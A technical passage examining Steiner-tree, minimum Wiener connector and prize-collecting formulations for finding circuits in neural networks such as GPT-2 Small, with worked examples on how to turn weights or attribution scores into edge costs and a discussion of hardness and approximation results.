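The path program is difficult to solve because of its size. It has about 50 billion variables for a fully connected network with 50 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output. If every unit keeps only its ten strongest incoming edges, at most about 11,000 paths remain and the program becomes easy to solve. Edges that skip layers are less of a problem, because one can split them with pass-through nodes that add nothing to the objective. But a path in GPT-2 Small can have 25 edges, because it can run through 12 layers, each with attention heads followed by an MLP block. Without heavy pruning, there are then far too many paths.

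For graphs of any depth, Grandoni and colleagues achieve a ratio of O(log²k / log log k), but their running time is n^O(log⁵k). This is quasi-polynomial, meaning the exponent grows as a power of a logarithm. For 50 terminals, log⁵k is about 900. *Randomized Rounding over Dynamic Programs* (2025) trades ratio against running time, with a ratio of O((n^ε/ε)·log²k) in time n^O(1/ε). Its method can also impose soft limits on how many edges leave each node. On a reversed network, this would limit how many inputs each unit keeps, which might make the result easier to read. According to Chekuri and Jain, it was still a major open question in July 2026 whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio that is a fixed power of log k.

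Directed Steiner forest is harder still. The best approximation ratios that Chekuri and Jain list are O(k^(1/2+ε)) for k pairs and O(n^(2/3+ε)) for n nodes. With 500 pairs, √k alone is about 22. Their own results are much stronger but require planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. A network is not planar if three of its units all feed the same three units in the next layer.

### Dense layers and direct edges

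In a fully connected network, equal edge costs give an algorithm almost no basis for choosing between hidden units. Suppose k inputs lead to one output through L hidden layers, each with w units. Every path from an input to the output passes through all L layers, so a solution needs at least one unit from each layer, and one is enough. An optimal tree therefore has k inputs, L hidden units and the output, connected by k + L edges. Any unit can represent its layer, so there are w^L optimal trees. With 50 inputs and three layers of 1,000 units, there are a billion optimal trees, each with 53 edges. Which one an algorithm returns depends on the order in which the program happens to list the units.

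Transformers have a further problem because edges can skip layers. In *Query Circuits*, a study of circuits for single prompts, Wu and Barez (2026) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. Their graph has one input node, 144 attention heads, 12 blocks of neurons and one output. Each head has three inputs, called queries, keys and values. Counting each input separately gives 31,320 edges into heads and 1,014 into blocks, which leaves 157 into the output. That is one more than the number of heads and blocks, so the input must have a direct edge to the output.

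If the terminals are the input and the output and every edge has the same cost, the optimal solution is the single edge from the input to the output. This edge passes through no head or block, so a reader learns nothing from it about how the model works. Deleting it doesn't help much, because 444 two-edge paths, each through a single component, then tie for the optimum.

A finer graph with separate nodes for each word position has a similar weakness. Only the last word has a direct edge to the output that predicts the next word. Information from earlier words must pass through an attention head, but any one of the 144 is enough.

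The edge costs determine the solution in both dense networks and transformers. They have to come from the trained model, either from its weights or from attribution scores, and every common way of converting these into costs has some flaw.

### Turning weights into costs

One natural choice is to set the cost of an edge to 1 divided by the magnitude of its weight. In the small network, the h1 connector then costs 2.40 and the split connector 2.54, so minimizing cost selects the h1 connector, which is less faithful. Dividing 1 by attribution scores instead selected the split connector. The two edges into o both have weight 1, but their scores are 11 and 9 because the scores also depend on the size of the signal on each edge.

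The scale of the weights is also partly arbitrary. If a hidden unit replaces negative sums with zero, multiplying all its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. If edge costs are the inverse of the weights, the costs of its incoming edges fall to a tenth and those of its outgoing edges rise tenfold. A solution that depends on which of these equivalent networks training produced gives little information about the function the network computes.

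Negative logarithms seem to fix this. If each edge has length −log|weight|, the length of a path is the negative logarithm of the magnitude of the product of its weights, so the shortest path is the one whose product has the largest magnitude. Rescaling a hidden unit leaves that product unchanged. In the small network with all inputs at 1, the product is also the path's contribution to the output. The path from c through h2 contributes 7 × 1 = 7, and all six paths together contribute 20.

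Two problems arise when paths become trees. Weights above 1 have negative costs, so we must first divide every weight by the largest, 7 here, which adds log 7 to the cost of every edge. The h1 connector and the split connector then cost exactly the same, 4.57. Dividing by any larger number would make the h1 connector cost less than the split connector, only because it has fewer edges.

The other fault comes from shared edges. A tree counts the cost of an edge once, however many inputs use it. If three inputs enter h1 and one edge leaves it, multiplying the incoming weights by 10 lowers the cost of three edges, while dividing the outgoing weight by 10 raises the cost of only one. The choice of hub therefore depends on the scaling again. The table gives the total costs for three versions of the small network that compute the same function, with each version's largest weight as the divisor.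 The "h2 connector" joins all three inputs to o through h2.

| Version of the network | h1 connector | Split connector | h2 connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 4.57 | 4.57 | 5.84 |
| h1's incoming weights × 10, outgoing ÷ 10 | 7.82 | 12.09 | 13.70 |
| h1's incoming weights ÷ 10, outgoing × 10 | 10.60 | 8.65 | 7.26 |

Steiner trees are useful here because an edge's length is counted only once, even when several paths share it. If it were counted every time a path used the edge, the total would be the sum of the path lengths, and the problem would reduce to the easy one of finding a shortest path for each input.

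He and colleagues, who use weights as a baseline, note two more limitations. Weights are the same for every task, so they can't isolate one behaviour in a network that has several. In a language model, an edge between two heads represents many weights rather than a single number.

Attribution scores avoid the scaling problem, since rescaling a hidden unit doesn't change how removing a signal affects the output. But they don't suit logarithms. Summing the logarithms of scores along a path amounts to multiplying the scores, which has no clear meaning because each score already measures an effect on the final output. Adding the scores themselves isn't right either, because, as Wu and Barez point out, the effect of corrupting two edges together generally differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the small network, the edge from c to h2 scores 7 and the edge from h2 to o scores 9, but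 removing both lowers the output by 9, not 16, because the same signal runs through both.

Backup routes cause a worse problem. Suppose an output equals 1 if at least one of two signals is on, and both are on. Removing either one changes nothing, so both edges score zero and have infinite length if length is the inverse of the score. A Steiner tree would avoid both edges, although removing both would change the output to 0.

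Scores can also be negative, when an edge lowers the output. Using absolute values treats helpful and harmful edges alike and ignores the possibility that two strong paths cancel. Keeping the signs can lead to negative costs. With a single input, negative costs cause no problems in a graph without loops. He and colleagues search for the path with the highest total score, which is the same as minimising total cost when each edge's cost is its negated score. They go through the units in order from input to output and record the best total so far at each one. Their algorithm takes the highest-scoring edge not yet in the circuit, adds the best complete path through it, and repeats. Adding scores favours long paths if some edges skip layers, since three edges that score 2 each beat a direct edge that scores 5.

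With several terminals, negative costs undermine the objective. Adding an edge never breaks a path, so the minimum-cost directed subgraph includes every edge with a negative cost, whether or not it helps join the terminals. Approximation ratios also lose their meaning. If the optimum is −10, a solution that costs at most twice the optimum would have to cost −20 or less, which is impossible.

Another option is to normalise at each unit, dividing the signal on each incoming edge by the total signal the unit receives and taking the negative logarithm of that share as the edge's cost. No share exceeds 1, so no cost is negative, and rescaling has no effect. With all inputs at 1, the shares in the small network are 5/11, 5/11 and 1/11 into h1, 1/9, 1/9 and 7/9 into h2, and 11/20 and 9/20 into o. The product along the path from c through h2 is 7/20, which is exactly the fraction of the output that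 the path supplies. The split connector, which is more faithful, now has a cost of 3.22, clearly below the h1 connector's 4.57.

This works because every signal in the example is positive. If a unit receives 100 and −99, it passes on only 1, but each signal has a share of about half by absolute value. Wide layers are also a problem. If a unit reads 1,000 equally strong inputs, each edge costs ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and a path through three such units costs about 20.7. A direct edge that supplies only 0.1% of the output costs 6.9, so it has a lower cost than the path even if the hidden layers together supply the other 99.9%. Normalisation is probably the most defensible of these conversions for a network with a few strong connections per unit, but in a wide transformer it can bring back the direct-edge solution.

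### What the hardness results assume

Researchers have proved limits on all these problems under different assumptions, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 affected only some of these limits. ETH was the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables requires time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. The table lists the main limits. In it, "NP is quasi-polynomial" means that every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

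| Limit | Holds unless | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No exact polynomial-time algorithm for Steiner trees, directed or undirected | P = NP | Stands |
| No ratio of 0.99 ln N for the fewest hidden units | P = NP | Stands |
| No ratio of O(log^(2−ε) k) for directed Steiner trees | NP is quasi-polynomial, with randomness allowed | Assumption untouched |
| No quasi-polynomial algorithm with a ratio growing more slowly than log²k / log log k | The Projection Games Conjecture is false, or NP problems have randomised algorithms in time 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0 | Assumptions untouched |
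| No ratio that is a power of log n for directed Steiner forest | NP is quasi-polynomial | Assumption untouched |
| No exact Steiner algorithm in time 2^o(k) for k terminals, times a polynomial | ETH is false | Support lost |

The three "untouched" entries depend on how fast the new algorithms are. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, give the sharper bound of 2^O(n/√log n) for 3-SAT with n variables and a proportional number of clauses. For a million variables, n/√log n is about 220,000. A quasi-polynomial algorithm with exponent (log n)³ would bring this down to about 8,000, and a 2^(n^0.5) algorithm to 1,000. As n grows, n/√log n eventually exceeds n^0.99 and every other fixed power of n below 1. The refutation therefore doesn't come near the assumptions behind these three limits. (The Projection Games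 Conjecture is a separate assumption, about how hard it is to satisfy even a small part of certain systems of constraints.)

The last entry in the table has an almost equally strong replacement. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, under which satisfiability for formulas of length L has no algorithm in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues also prove that if a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a problem whose parameter is at most proportional to s, the hypothesis rules out algorithms for that problem whose exponent is the parameter raised to any fixed power below 1, such as 0.99.

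This rule applies to Steiner trees through vertex cover, the problem of picking the fewest nodes of a graph so that every edge has at least one picked end. The textbook reduction from 3-SAT to vertex cover produces a graph proportional in size to the formula. Each edge of that graph can then become an input, and each node a hidden unit that feeds the output. Finding a minimum-weight Steiner tree for the inputs and the output solves the vertex cover problem. The number of terminals stays proportional to s, so the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out time 2^(k^0.99), even in networks where each input feeds only two hidden units. An algorithm that runs in time 2^(k/√log k) would have contradicted ETH, but it does not contradict any hypothesis that still stands.

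Bounds that assumed the strong version of ETH lose more, because that hypothesis fixed the base of the exponential and no version of the Satisfiability Hypothesis can. Brunner and colleagues note that a related hypothesis remains open, namely that satisfiability has no algorithm much faster than 2^n when clauses can be of any length.

None of this currently makes connectors easier to compute. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Strassle and Subercaseaux extend the speed-up to every problem in NP. If a computation guesses a solution and checks it in t steps, a deterministic algorithm can solve the same problem in time 2^O(t/√log t). But checking a connector requires reading the graph, so t is at least the number of edges. For ten inputs in a graph with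 32,491 edges, the exponent would be in the thousands, while the Dreyfus–Wagner method has an exponential factor of only 3^10, or about 59,000.

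## Minimum Wiener connectors: keeping all selected units close together

Minimising total edge weight does not limit the distance between terminals. If ten terminals form a chain, the two at the ends are nine steps apart, but when all edges have equal weight, the chain has the same total weight as any other tree with nine edges. A minimum Wiener connector is an alternative when all the selected units should be close to each other.

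The name comes from the Wiener index of a connected graph H, which is

W(H) = Σ d_H(u, v), summed over all pairs of nodes u and v in H,

where d_H(u, v) is the number of edges on a shortest path between u and v inside H. According to *Geometric Spanning Trees Minimizing the Wiener Index* (2023), the chemist Harry Wiener introduced the index in 1947. He used it to describe the structure of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges.

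Four nodes in a line have an index of 10, since three pairs are 1 apart, two pairs are 2 apart and one pair is 3 apart. Four nodes in a star, with one in the centre, have an index of 9. *Selected topics on Wiener index* (2023) gives the rule that, among trees with the same number of nodes, the line has the largest index and the star the smallest. A complete graph, which has an edge between every pair of nodes, has an even smaller index.

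Ruchansky and colleagues define the minimum Wiener connector as the connector with the smallest Wiener index in an undirected graph where every edge has length 1. The index is the sum of the distances between all pairs of units in the solution, including units that are not terminals. If two units in the solution share an edge in the original graph, the solution includes that edge too, because leaving it out would raise their distance from 1 to at least 2. The choice of units therefore determines the solution, which need not be a tree.

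### Size and spread

A graph with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of nodes, so its Wiener index is this number times the average distance. Adding a unit increases the number of pairs but may reduce the average distance. The new unit lowers the index only if it reduces the total distance among the existing units by more than the sum of its own distances to them. This trade-off keeps solutions small without requiring the user to set a size limit, as many earlier methods do.

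In the small network, with a, b, c and o as terminals, the h1 connector has four pairs at distance 1 and six at distance 2, for an index of 16. Adding h2 creates four more pairs at distance 1 and one at distance 2 without shortening any existing distance, so the index rises to 22. The minimum is 16, which the connector that uses h2 instead of h1 also achieves. The split connector, taken as a tree with five edges, has an index of 32, mostly because c is far from a, b and h1.

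Extra units help when the terminals would otherwise form a long chain. Suppose ten terminals form a line, one extra node has edges to the first six terminals, and another has edges to the last six. The optimal Steiner tree is the line, with a Wiener index of 165. Adding either extra node lowers the index to 151, and adding both lowers it to 142. Ruchansky and colleagues use an example with these totals to show that the Steiner tree and Wiener connector problems have different solutions. With both extra nodes, the number of pairs grows from 45 to 66, but the average distance falls from about 3.7 to 2.2. The best connector has 21 edges, compared with nine in the Steiner tree, and no tree in this graph has an index as low as 142.

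The gap between the two objectives has no upper limit. If 100 terminals form a line and one extra node has an edge to each of them, the Steiner tree is the line itself, with a Wiener index of 166,650. Adding the extra node lowers the index to 9,901.

In a dense layer, the Wiener index penalises unnecessary units more heavily than edge cost does. In the earlier network with 50 inputs, one output and a fully connected hidden layer, a tree with 50 hidden units has about twice the edge cost of a tree with one. The Wiener index is lowest with one hidden unit, at 2,601. With 50 hidden units and all the edges among the chosen units, it is 7,550, almost three times as high.

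### Finding the exact minimum

Two special cases are easy. If there are only two terminals, any shortest path between them is optimal. If every node is a terminal, the answer is the whole graph.

Finding a minimum Wiener connector is NP-hard even on networks with one hidden layer. The proof uses the same reduction from vertex cover as the proof for Steiner trees. Each edge of a graph becomes an input, and each node becomes a hidden unit that feeds a single output. A set of hidden units connects the inputs to the output exactly when the corresponding nodes form a vertex cover.

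Suppose there are m inputs and a solution uses t hidden units. The output is 1 step from each hidden unit and 2 from each input. Two hidden units are 2 apart, a hidden unit and an input are at most 3 apart, and two inputs are at most 4 apart. Adding these up gives an index of at most

t² + 3mt + 2m².

The true index is slightly lower, because some hidden units read the input in question directly and some pairs of inputs share a hidden unit. Apart from this correction, fewer hidden units mean a lower index, so finding the minimum index would also give the size of the smallest vertex cover.

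Ruchansky and colleagues prove a stronger result by limiting how many edges each node of the vertex cover graph can have. If the limit is d, any cover needs at least m/d nodes, so t is at least a fixed fraction of m. Making the cover larger by a fixed percentage then raises the index by at least some smaller fixed percentage. Irit Dinur and Shmuel Safra had already shown that closely approximating the smallest cover is NP-hard on such graphs. Unless P = NP, the minimum Wiener connector problem therefore has no polynomial-time approximation scheme, which is a method that can achieve any chosen ratio above 1. Some fixed ratio may still be achievable.

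For a fixed number of terminals, an exact polynomial-time algorithm exists, but it is too slow to use in practice. It relies on the fact that an optimal connector can be built from shortest paths between a limited number of pivotal units, which are terminals or units where three or more routes meet. For k terminals, the proof allows for up to k⁴ meeting points, and the algorithm tries every set of that size. With three terminals, each set has 81 units, and a graph with 1,000 units has about 10^120 such sets.

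The Dreyfus–Wagner method needs only millions of steps for a Steiner tree of that size, because it can optimise each branch separately. No method this simple works for the Wiener index, because the distance between two units on different branches depends on both branches, and every unit added to one branch forms a new pair with every unit in the others.

### Reducing the problem to Steiner trees

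The approximation algorithm of Ruchansky and colleagues replaces the Wiener index with a series of simpler objectives, the last of which is an ordinary Steiner tree problem:

1. Choose a root r. Instead of adding up the distances between all pairs, multiply the number of units by the sum of their distances to r.
2. Measure those distances in the original graph. Distances inside the solution are unknown until the solution is.
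3. Replace the product with a sum, λ × (number of units) + (sum of distances to r)/λ, where λ is a positive number that sets the balance between size and distance.
4. Give each edge between units u and v the weight λ + max(d(r, u), d(r, v))/λ, where d is the distance in the original graph.
5. Find a Steiner tree for these weights with a fast algorithm that has a ratio of 2.
6. Go through the tree from the root. Wherever a unit is more than 1 + √2 (about 2.41) times as far from the root as it is in the original graph, add a shortest path to it.
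7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with each terminal as the root and with a range of values for λ, and keep the best result.

Step 1 works because the product is within a factor of two of the index W if the root is well chosen. The product is at least W for any root, because a route from u to v through the root is at least as long as the direct one. It is at most 2W for the best root, because that root's sum of distances is no larger than the average over all possible roots. In the h1 connector, with h1 as the root, the product is 5 × 4 = 20 and the index is 16.

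Step 3 uses the inequality xy ≤ (λx + y/λ)²/4, which holds for all positive x and y and becomes an equality when λ = √(y/x). The right value of λ is therefore the square root of the average distance to the root in the best solution. That solution is unknown, but its average distance can't exceed the number of units in the graph, so a short list of guesses is enough. The algorithm tries powers of 1 + β, where the user chooses β > 0. A smaller β gives a finer list and a longer running time.

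After step 3, every unit has a cost of λ + d(r, u)/λ, which makes this a node-weighted Steiner tree problem. In general, such problems are as hard to approximate as set cover. The costs here are easier to handle because two units that share an edge differ by at most 1 in their distance to the root. Moving the costs from units to edges, as step 4 does, changes the total by at most a factor of 2, apart from a fixed term for the root. In the small network, with a as the root and λ = 1, the two edges at a weigh 2 and the other six weigh 3. A tree through one hidden unit weighs 11, and a tree through both weighs at least 13.

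The line of ten terminals shows the effect of the repair step. Step 5 returns the line for every root and λ, since its edges are the lightest way to join neighbouring terminals. If the root is the first terminal, the sixth is five steps away along the line but only two steps away through the first extra node. The ratio of 2.5 is above the threshold, so step 6 adds that node. No further repair is needed, and no other choice of root adds both extra nodes. The algorithm returns a connector with a Wiener index of 151, about 6% above the optimal 142.

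### The proved ratio and the measured error

The approximation ratio is 792(1 + β)², the product of the losses from each simplification. Replacing pairs with a root loses a factor of 2, and trying only terminals as roots, instead of every unit, loses a factor of 3. The Steiner algorithm and the move from units to edges each lose a factor of 2, and their combined factor of 4 is squared to 16 because the original objective was a product. The repair step loses a factor of 4 + 3√2, or about 8.2. These factors multiply to just under 792, and the error in guessing λ adds the factor of (1 + β)². Ruchansky and colleagues suggest β = 1 as an example, which gives a ratio of 3,168.

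A ratio this large is almost uninformative for networks of moderate size. For example, the graph of GPT-2 Small has 158 nodes for its input, heads, blocks and output. Every unit has an edge from the input and an edge to the output, so no two units are more than 2 apart and the index of the whole graph is below 25,000. Any connector for ten terminals has an index of at least 45, so returning the entire graph would always be within a factor of 552 of the optimum, which is better than the algorithm's guarantee.

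Two changes would reduce the loss, but both would make the algorithm much slower. Trying every unit as a root would remove the factor of 3 and bring 792 down to 264. Using the Steiner algorithm with a ratio of 1.39 would reduce it further, to about 127. The algorithm currently runs in time roughly proportional to the number of terminals times the number of edges. No later work seems to have improved on the ratio, and *Distance-Based Community Search* (Bonchi, 2019), an overview by one of the algorithm's designers, still presents the 2015 algorithm as the central result.

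Measured errors are far smaller. To estimate them, Ruchansky and colleagues wrote the problem as an integer program and ran it through a commercial solver. An exact version has a variable for each unit, one for each pair of units, and more variables to trace a path between every chosen pair. It would need about 14 billion variables for a graph of 1,133 email users with 5,452 edges. They instead used a smaller program that measures distances in the original graph. This can only underestimate the Wiener index, so it still gives a valid lower bound.

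The table shows how far the algorithm's index was above the optimum on Ruchansky and colleagues' four small graphs. In each range, the lower figure compares the algorithm's result with the best solution the solver found, and the upper figure compares it with the best lower bound the solver proved.

| Graph | 3 terminals | 5 terminals | 10 terminals | 20 terminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| football (115 nodes) | 0 | 0–4.9% | 9.6–22% | 16.5–52.2% |
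| jazz (198 nodes) | 0 | 0 | 0–6.2% | 5.1–8.4% |
| celegans (453 nodes) | 0 | 0 | 0–1.3% | 0.66–1.1% |
| email (1,133 nodes) | 0 | 0–4.2% | 11.9–30.9% | 0–36.2% |

The algorithm found an optimal connector on every graph when there were three terminals. Errors tend to grow with the number of terminals, but the largest upper figures probably overstate the error because the solver ran out of memory in those cases. Although the results cover only one algorithm on four graphs, none of them layered, they are good evidence that the factor of 792 comes mainly from the proof technique.

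### Comparison with other connectors

Ruchansky and colleagues compared the algorithm with four other methods on six larger graphs, with up to 1.1 million nodes. One was a Steiner tree algorithm with a ratio of 2. Two others, personalised PageRank and the center-piece subgraph method, score each node by how often random walks from the terminals visit it. For both, the researchers added the highest-scoring nodes until the terminals were connected. The fourth method finds the cocktail party subgraph, a connected subgraph in which the least connected node has as many neighbours as possible.

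These are averages over five sets of ten terminals in the email graph. Density is the share of all possible edges that are present. A node's centrality is the share of shortest paths in the whole graph that run through it.

| Method | Nodes | Density | Average centrality | Wiener index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocktail party | 671 | 0.016 | below 0.01 | about 750,000 |
| Center-piece | 155 | 0.047 | 0.03 | 54,598 |
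| PageRank | 137 | 0.029 | 0.03 | 52,222 |
| Steiner tree | 26 | 0.080 | 0.09 | 1,200 |
| Wiener connector | 24 | 0.093 | 0.11 | 968 |

The first three methods are weak baselines because they are designed to find the community around the terminals without limiting its size. The Steiner tree is a stronger baseline, and its differences from the Wiener connector are modest. Across the six graphs, its Wiener index was between 24% and 65% higher, and its nodes were somewhat less central.

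The higher density is mostly an effect of size. Any tree with 24 nodes has a density of about 0.083, so a density of 0.093 corresponds to only two or three extra edges. The Wiener connector has fewer nodes than the Steiner tree because the Steiner algorithm is approximate. An optimal Steiner tree has the fewest nodes possible, so it could not have been larger than the Wiener connector.

On 110 standard test problems for Steiner trees, the Wiener algorithm again often found solutions with fewer nodes than the Steiner algorithm. In one of the two collections, many of its solutions were slightly larger but had a much lower Wiener index, as in the example with ten terminals in a line.

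Another experiment is more relevant to neural networks, where inputs and outputs are at opposite ends of the graph. On two large graphs with known communities, Ruchansky and colleagues drew the terminals from either one community or several. The random-walk methods returned subgraphs 7 to 11 times as large when the terminals came from several communities. Wiener connectors grew by only 30 to 40%, and Steiner trees by about the same.

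The case studies are more suggestive than conclusive. In a network of 15,312 human proteins, the researchers chose four that earlier studies had linked to diseases. The connector joined them through four others, including p53, which has a central role in cancer. The researchers found publications that linked the chosen proteins to the same diseases as their neighbours in the connector. But well-connected proteins such as p53 are among the most studied, so a literature search would probably find links for many other proteins. The researchers did not compare their results with those for randomly chosen proteins.

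In a graph of 1,141 Twitter users who took part in discussions of a 2014 conference, two connectors both included the most mentioned user. The index favours such hubs by design, because a node with many neighbours shortens many distances at once. (Whether hubs make for good explanations is a separate matter.)

### What the index measures in a layered network

The experiments above used social, biological and communication networks, in which any two nodes can be neighbours. In a layered network, two units in the same layer never share an edge, and most of the Wiener index can come from pairs of units with no signal passing between them.

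For 50 inputs joined to one output through a single hidden unit, the Wiener index is 2,601. The 1,225 pairs of inputs contribute 2,450, or 94%. The distances from the inputs to the output, which the analyst presumably wanted to keep short, contribute only 100. In a network with many inputs, minimising the index therefore mainly means bringing the inputs close to one another, which favours routes that merge early. Two inputs that both feed a unit in the first hidden layer are 2 apart, whereas two inputs whose routes first meet in the third are 6 apart.

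Since edge direction doesn't count, the inputs can meet at a unit that never affects the output. In an earlier example, a dead-end unit g reads a, b and c but has no edge to o, while p, q and r each carry one input to o. A connector through g and p has an index of 32, which is the minimum. The forward-only connector through p, q and r, the only one without g that joins all the terminals, has an index of 48. If one runs the optimal connector as a network, its output depends only on a. A minimum-cost undirected Steiner tree has the same fault here, but the forward-only connector is only 20% above the minimum in edge cost, compared with 50% in Wiener index.

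Adding g to the forward-only solution would not rescue the index either, since the total would then be 54.

The index also ignores edge strength. The h1 connector and its mirror image through h2 both have an index of 16, but they are not equally faithful. When only c is on, the h2 connector reproduces 7 of the full network's output of 8, while the h1 connector reproduces only 1.

A further consequence of the definition is that the analyst cannot select edges separately. Choosing both hidden units of the small network brings back all eight edges, so the split connector is never a solution. This can help faithfulness, because no signal between two chosen units is lost. It also makes the result harder to read. Twenty attention heads in GPT-2 Small, if no two shared a layer, could have up to 190 pairs with an edge between them. (The model has only 12 layers, so the real number would be somewhat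 lower.)

When the terminals are one input and one output, a minimum Wiener connector is a shortest path between them, so in GPT-2 Small it is also the direct edge from input to output. In fully connected networks, minimizing the Wiener index leaves the same ties as using equal edge costs, because any choice of one unit per hidden layer makes the distance between every pair of selected units as short as the layers allow.

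### Adding strength and direction

Edge strength is the easier of these to include. Each edge gets a length, such as 1 divided by its attribution score, and the distance between two units is the length of the shortest path between them. In the small network, the h1 connector then has a Wiener index of 5.96, its mirror image has 9.02, and the split connector and the whole network both have 4.42. The split connector matches the whole network because the three edges it omits are longer than the detours around them. In this example, adding attribution scores to the index changes the answer from the h1 connector to the more faithful split connector.

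The algorithm could still run on edges of different lengths, but the proof would no longer limit its error. Step 4 relies on neighbouring units being almost equally far from the root, and step 6 relies on a path of length 5 adding at most five units. Neither holds if one edge is 0.09 long and another is 1. The lengths would also inherit every weakness of the scores, such as infinite lengths where there are backup routes.

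A more basic difficulty is that the Wiener index isn't usually defined for directed graphs, according to the documentation of NetworkX, a software library for graphs. NetworkX's own version treats the distance from one node to another as infinite if no path leads from the first to the second. A feed-forward network has no loops, so its units can't all reach each other. Every connector in it would therefore have an infinite index, and minimising the index would be meaningless. The proof also fails, because no root can both receive signals from all the other units and send signals to all of them.

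A similar problem arises in networks that change over time. If one person writes to a second, who later writes to a third, information can pass from the first to the third but not back. Tsalouchidou, Bonchi and Baeza-Yates (2020), in *Adaptive Community Search in Dynamic Networks*, study connecting subgraphs for such networks and replace the Wiener index with network inefficiency, which stays finite when some pairs have no path between them.

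The most direct fix for a neural network is to count only the distances from inputs to outputs. This is a case of the problem in *Lower bound for the cost of connecting tree with given vertex degree* (Goubko and Kuznetsov, 2018), which is to minimise the weighted sum of distances between nodes, with a separate weight for each pair. Input–output pairs would have weight 1 and all others weight 0. But units inside the network then add nothing to the total, so leaving any out has no benefit, and the entire network is always optimal. Goubko and Kuznetsov note the same degenerate case, where the complete graph is an obvious solution if all graphs are allowed.

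Counting only the distances among terminals, in either direction, has the same defect, although a good approximation is easy to find. *Distributed Approximation of Minimum Routing Cost Trees* (2014) shows that one can build a tree of shortest paths from each of the k terminals and keep the one whose root has the smallest total distance to the other terminals. The total distance among terminals in this tree is at most 2 − 2/k times that in the original graph, or 1.5 times for four terminals, even if edges have different lengths. So the large factor in the Wiener problem comes from having to limit the number of units and the distances among them while also keeping terminals close.

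A size penalty solves the problem of free units. The uniform cost-distance Steiner tree problem is to find a tree that minimises its total edge length plus a weighted sum of the distances from a root to the terminals. With the output as the root and the inputs as terminals, this objective favours a small connector with short routes to the output. If every edge has length 1 and every input has weight 1, the objective is 4 + 6 = 10 for the h1 connector and 5 + 6 = 11 for the split connector. If edge lengths are instead 1 divided by the attribution scores, the values are 3.16 and 1.58, respectively, so the split connector is better.

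This objective has a far stronger approximation guarantee than the Wiener index. Perner (2026) proves an approximation ratio of 2.041 in *Pairwise Reconnection for Uniform Cost-Distance Steiner Trees*. The algorithm starts from an approximate Steiner tree and builds two improved versions. One gives selected terminals a direct route to the root, and the other pairs up selected terminals and lets each pair share part of a route. The algorithm returns the version with the lower objective value.

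The analyst might instead want to measure size by the number of units and distance by attribution scores. The best guarantee is weaker when size and distance use separate edge weights. The algorithm in *Cost-Distance Steiner Trees for Timing-Constrained Global Routing* (2025), which comes from chip design, has an expected approximation ratio of O(log t) for t terminals.

Both guarantees are for undirected graphs. If edges have direction and the distances have zero weight, the problem becomes the directed Steiner tree problem, which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate within a constant ratio in general unless P = NP. An exact solution is still practical for a handful of inputs and one output. The Dreyfus–Wagner recursion already tracks which inputs each branch carries, so it only has to multiply each edge's length by 1 plus the total weight of those inputs. The 1 counts the edge toward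 the size, and the weights count it toward the inputs' distances to the output.

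## Prize-collecting variants: leaving out units that cost too much to join

Steiner trees and Wiener connectors must contain every terminal, so one irrelevant input can distort the solution. Suppose the small network gains a fourth input d, which has almost no effect on the output and whose only route to o is a separate chain of ten edges. If every edge counts equally, the smallest tree connecting a, b, c and o has four edges. Making d a terminal raises this to 14, so most of the tree is there only to connect d. The minimum Wiener index rises from 16 to 526.

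An analyst often can't tell in advance which inputs are irrelevant, since that is part of what the analysis should find out. The prize-collecting Steiner tree problem lets the solution omit a terminal at a price. Each unit v has a prize p(v), which is zero or more, and one unit, the root, must be in the solution. Among all trees T that contain the root, the task is to find one with the smallest

Σ cost(e), summed over the edges e of T, + Σ p(v), summed over the units v outside T.

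A unit with a very large prize is in effect a fixed terminal. The prize-collecting version therefore includes the ordinary Steiner tree problem as a special case, and the hardness results for the ordinary problem apply to it too.

In the small network, let o be the root, let every edge cost 2, and let a, b and c have prizes of 5, 3 and 1. The hidden units have no prizes.

| Inputs joined to o | Edge costs | Prizes forfeited | Total |
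|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| a | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| a and b | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| a, b and c | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The best solution joins a and b and leaves out c, because the extra edge needed to reach c costs more than c's prize. Input b is worth including only because a is also included. On its own, b would need two edges at a total cost of 4, more than its prize of 3.

Multiplying all the prizes by the same number can change the size of the solution. Doubling them raises c's prize to 2, the cost of its edge, so joining a and b ties with joining all three, each with a total of 8. With a multiplier above 2, joining all three is the only optimum. With a multiplier below 0.75, the best choice is to join nothing.

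No multiplier makes input a alone the best choice, so the solution jumps from no inputs to two. The solutions for different multipliers also need not be nested. A hidden unit can drop out as the multiplier rises, because a different hub may connect the larger set of inputs at a lower total cost.

### Attribution scores as prizes

Attribution scores could serve as prizes, since they estimate how much each unit matters. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) computes suitable scores for language models. Each node in its graphs is the model's internal state at one layer and one text position, with a score for its contribution to the model's preference for one continuation over another. The method discards weak edges separately for each pair of layers, then keeps every node that still has a path to the final prediction. It doesn't solve a Steiner problem, and it can keep a node that no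 longer has a path from an input. A prize-collecting tree would weigh the scores against connection costs to decide which nodes to include.

In the small network with all inputs at 1, setting a or b to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting c to zero lowers it by 8. With these scores as prizes and every edge at cost 2, the optimum joins all three inputs for a total cost of 8. It can do so through either hidden unit, so the h1 connector and its mirror image are still tied.

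Giving the hidden units prizes as well, 11 for h1 and 9 for h2, brings both into the solution but doesn't settle how to connect them. The split connector costs 10, but so does a far less faithful tree that routes a and b through h2 and c through h1. Prizes determine which units are worth joining, but the route depends on edge costs. A faithful solution therefore still needs edge costs that reflect the trained model, and converting weights or scores into such costs remains difficult.

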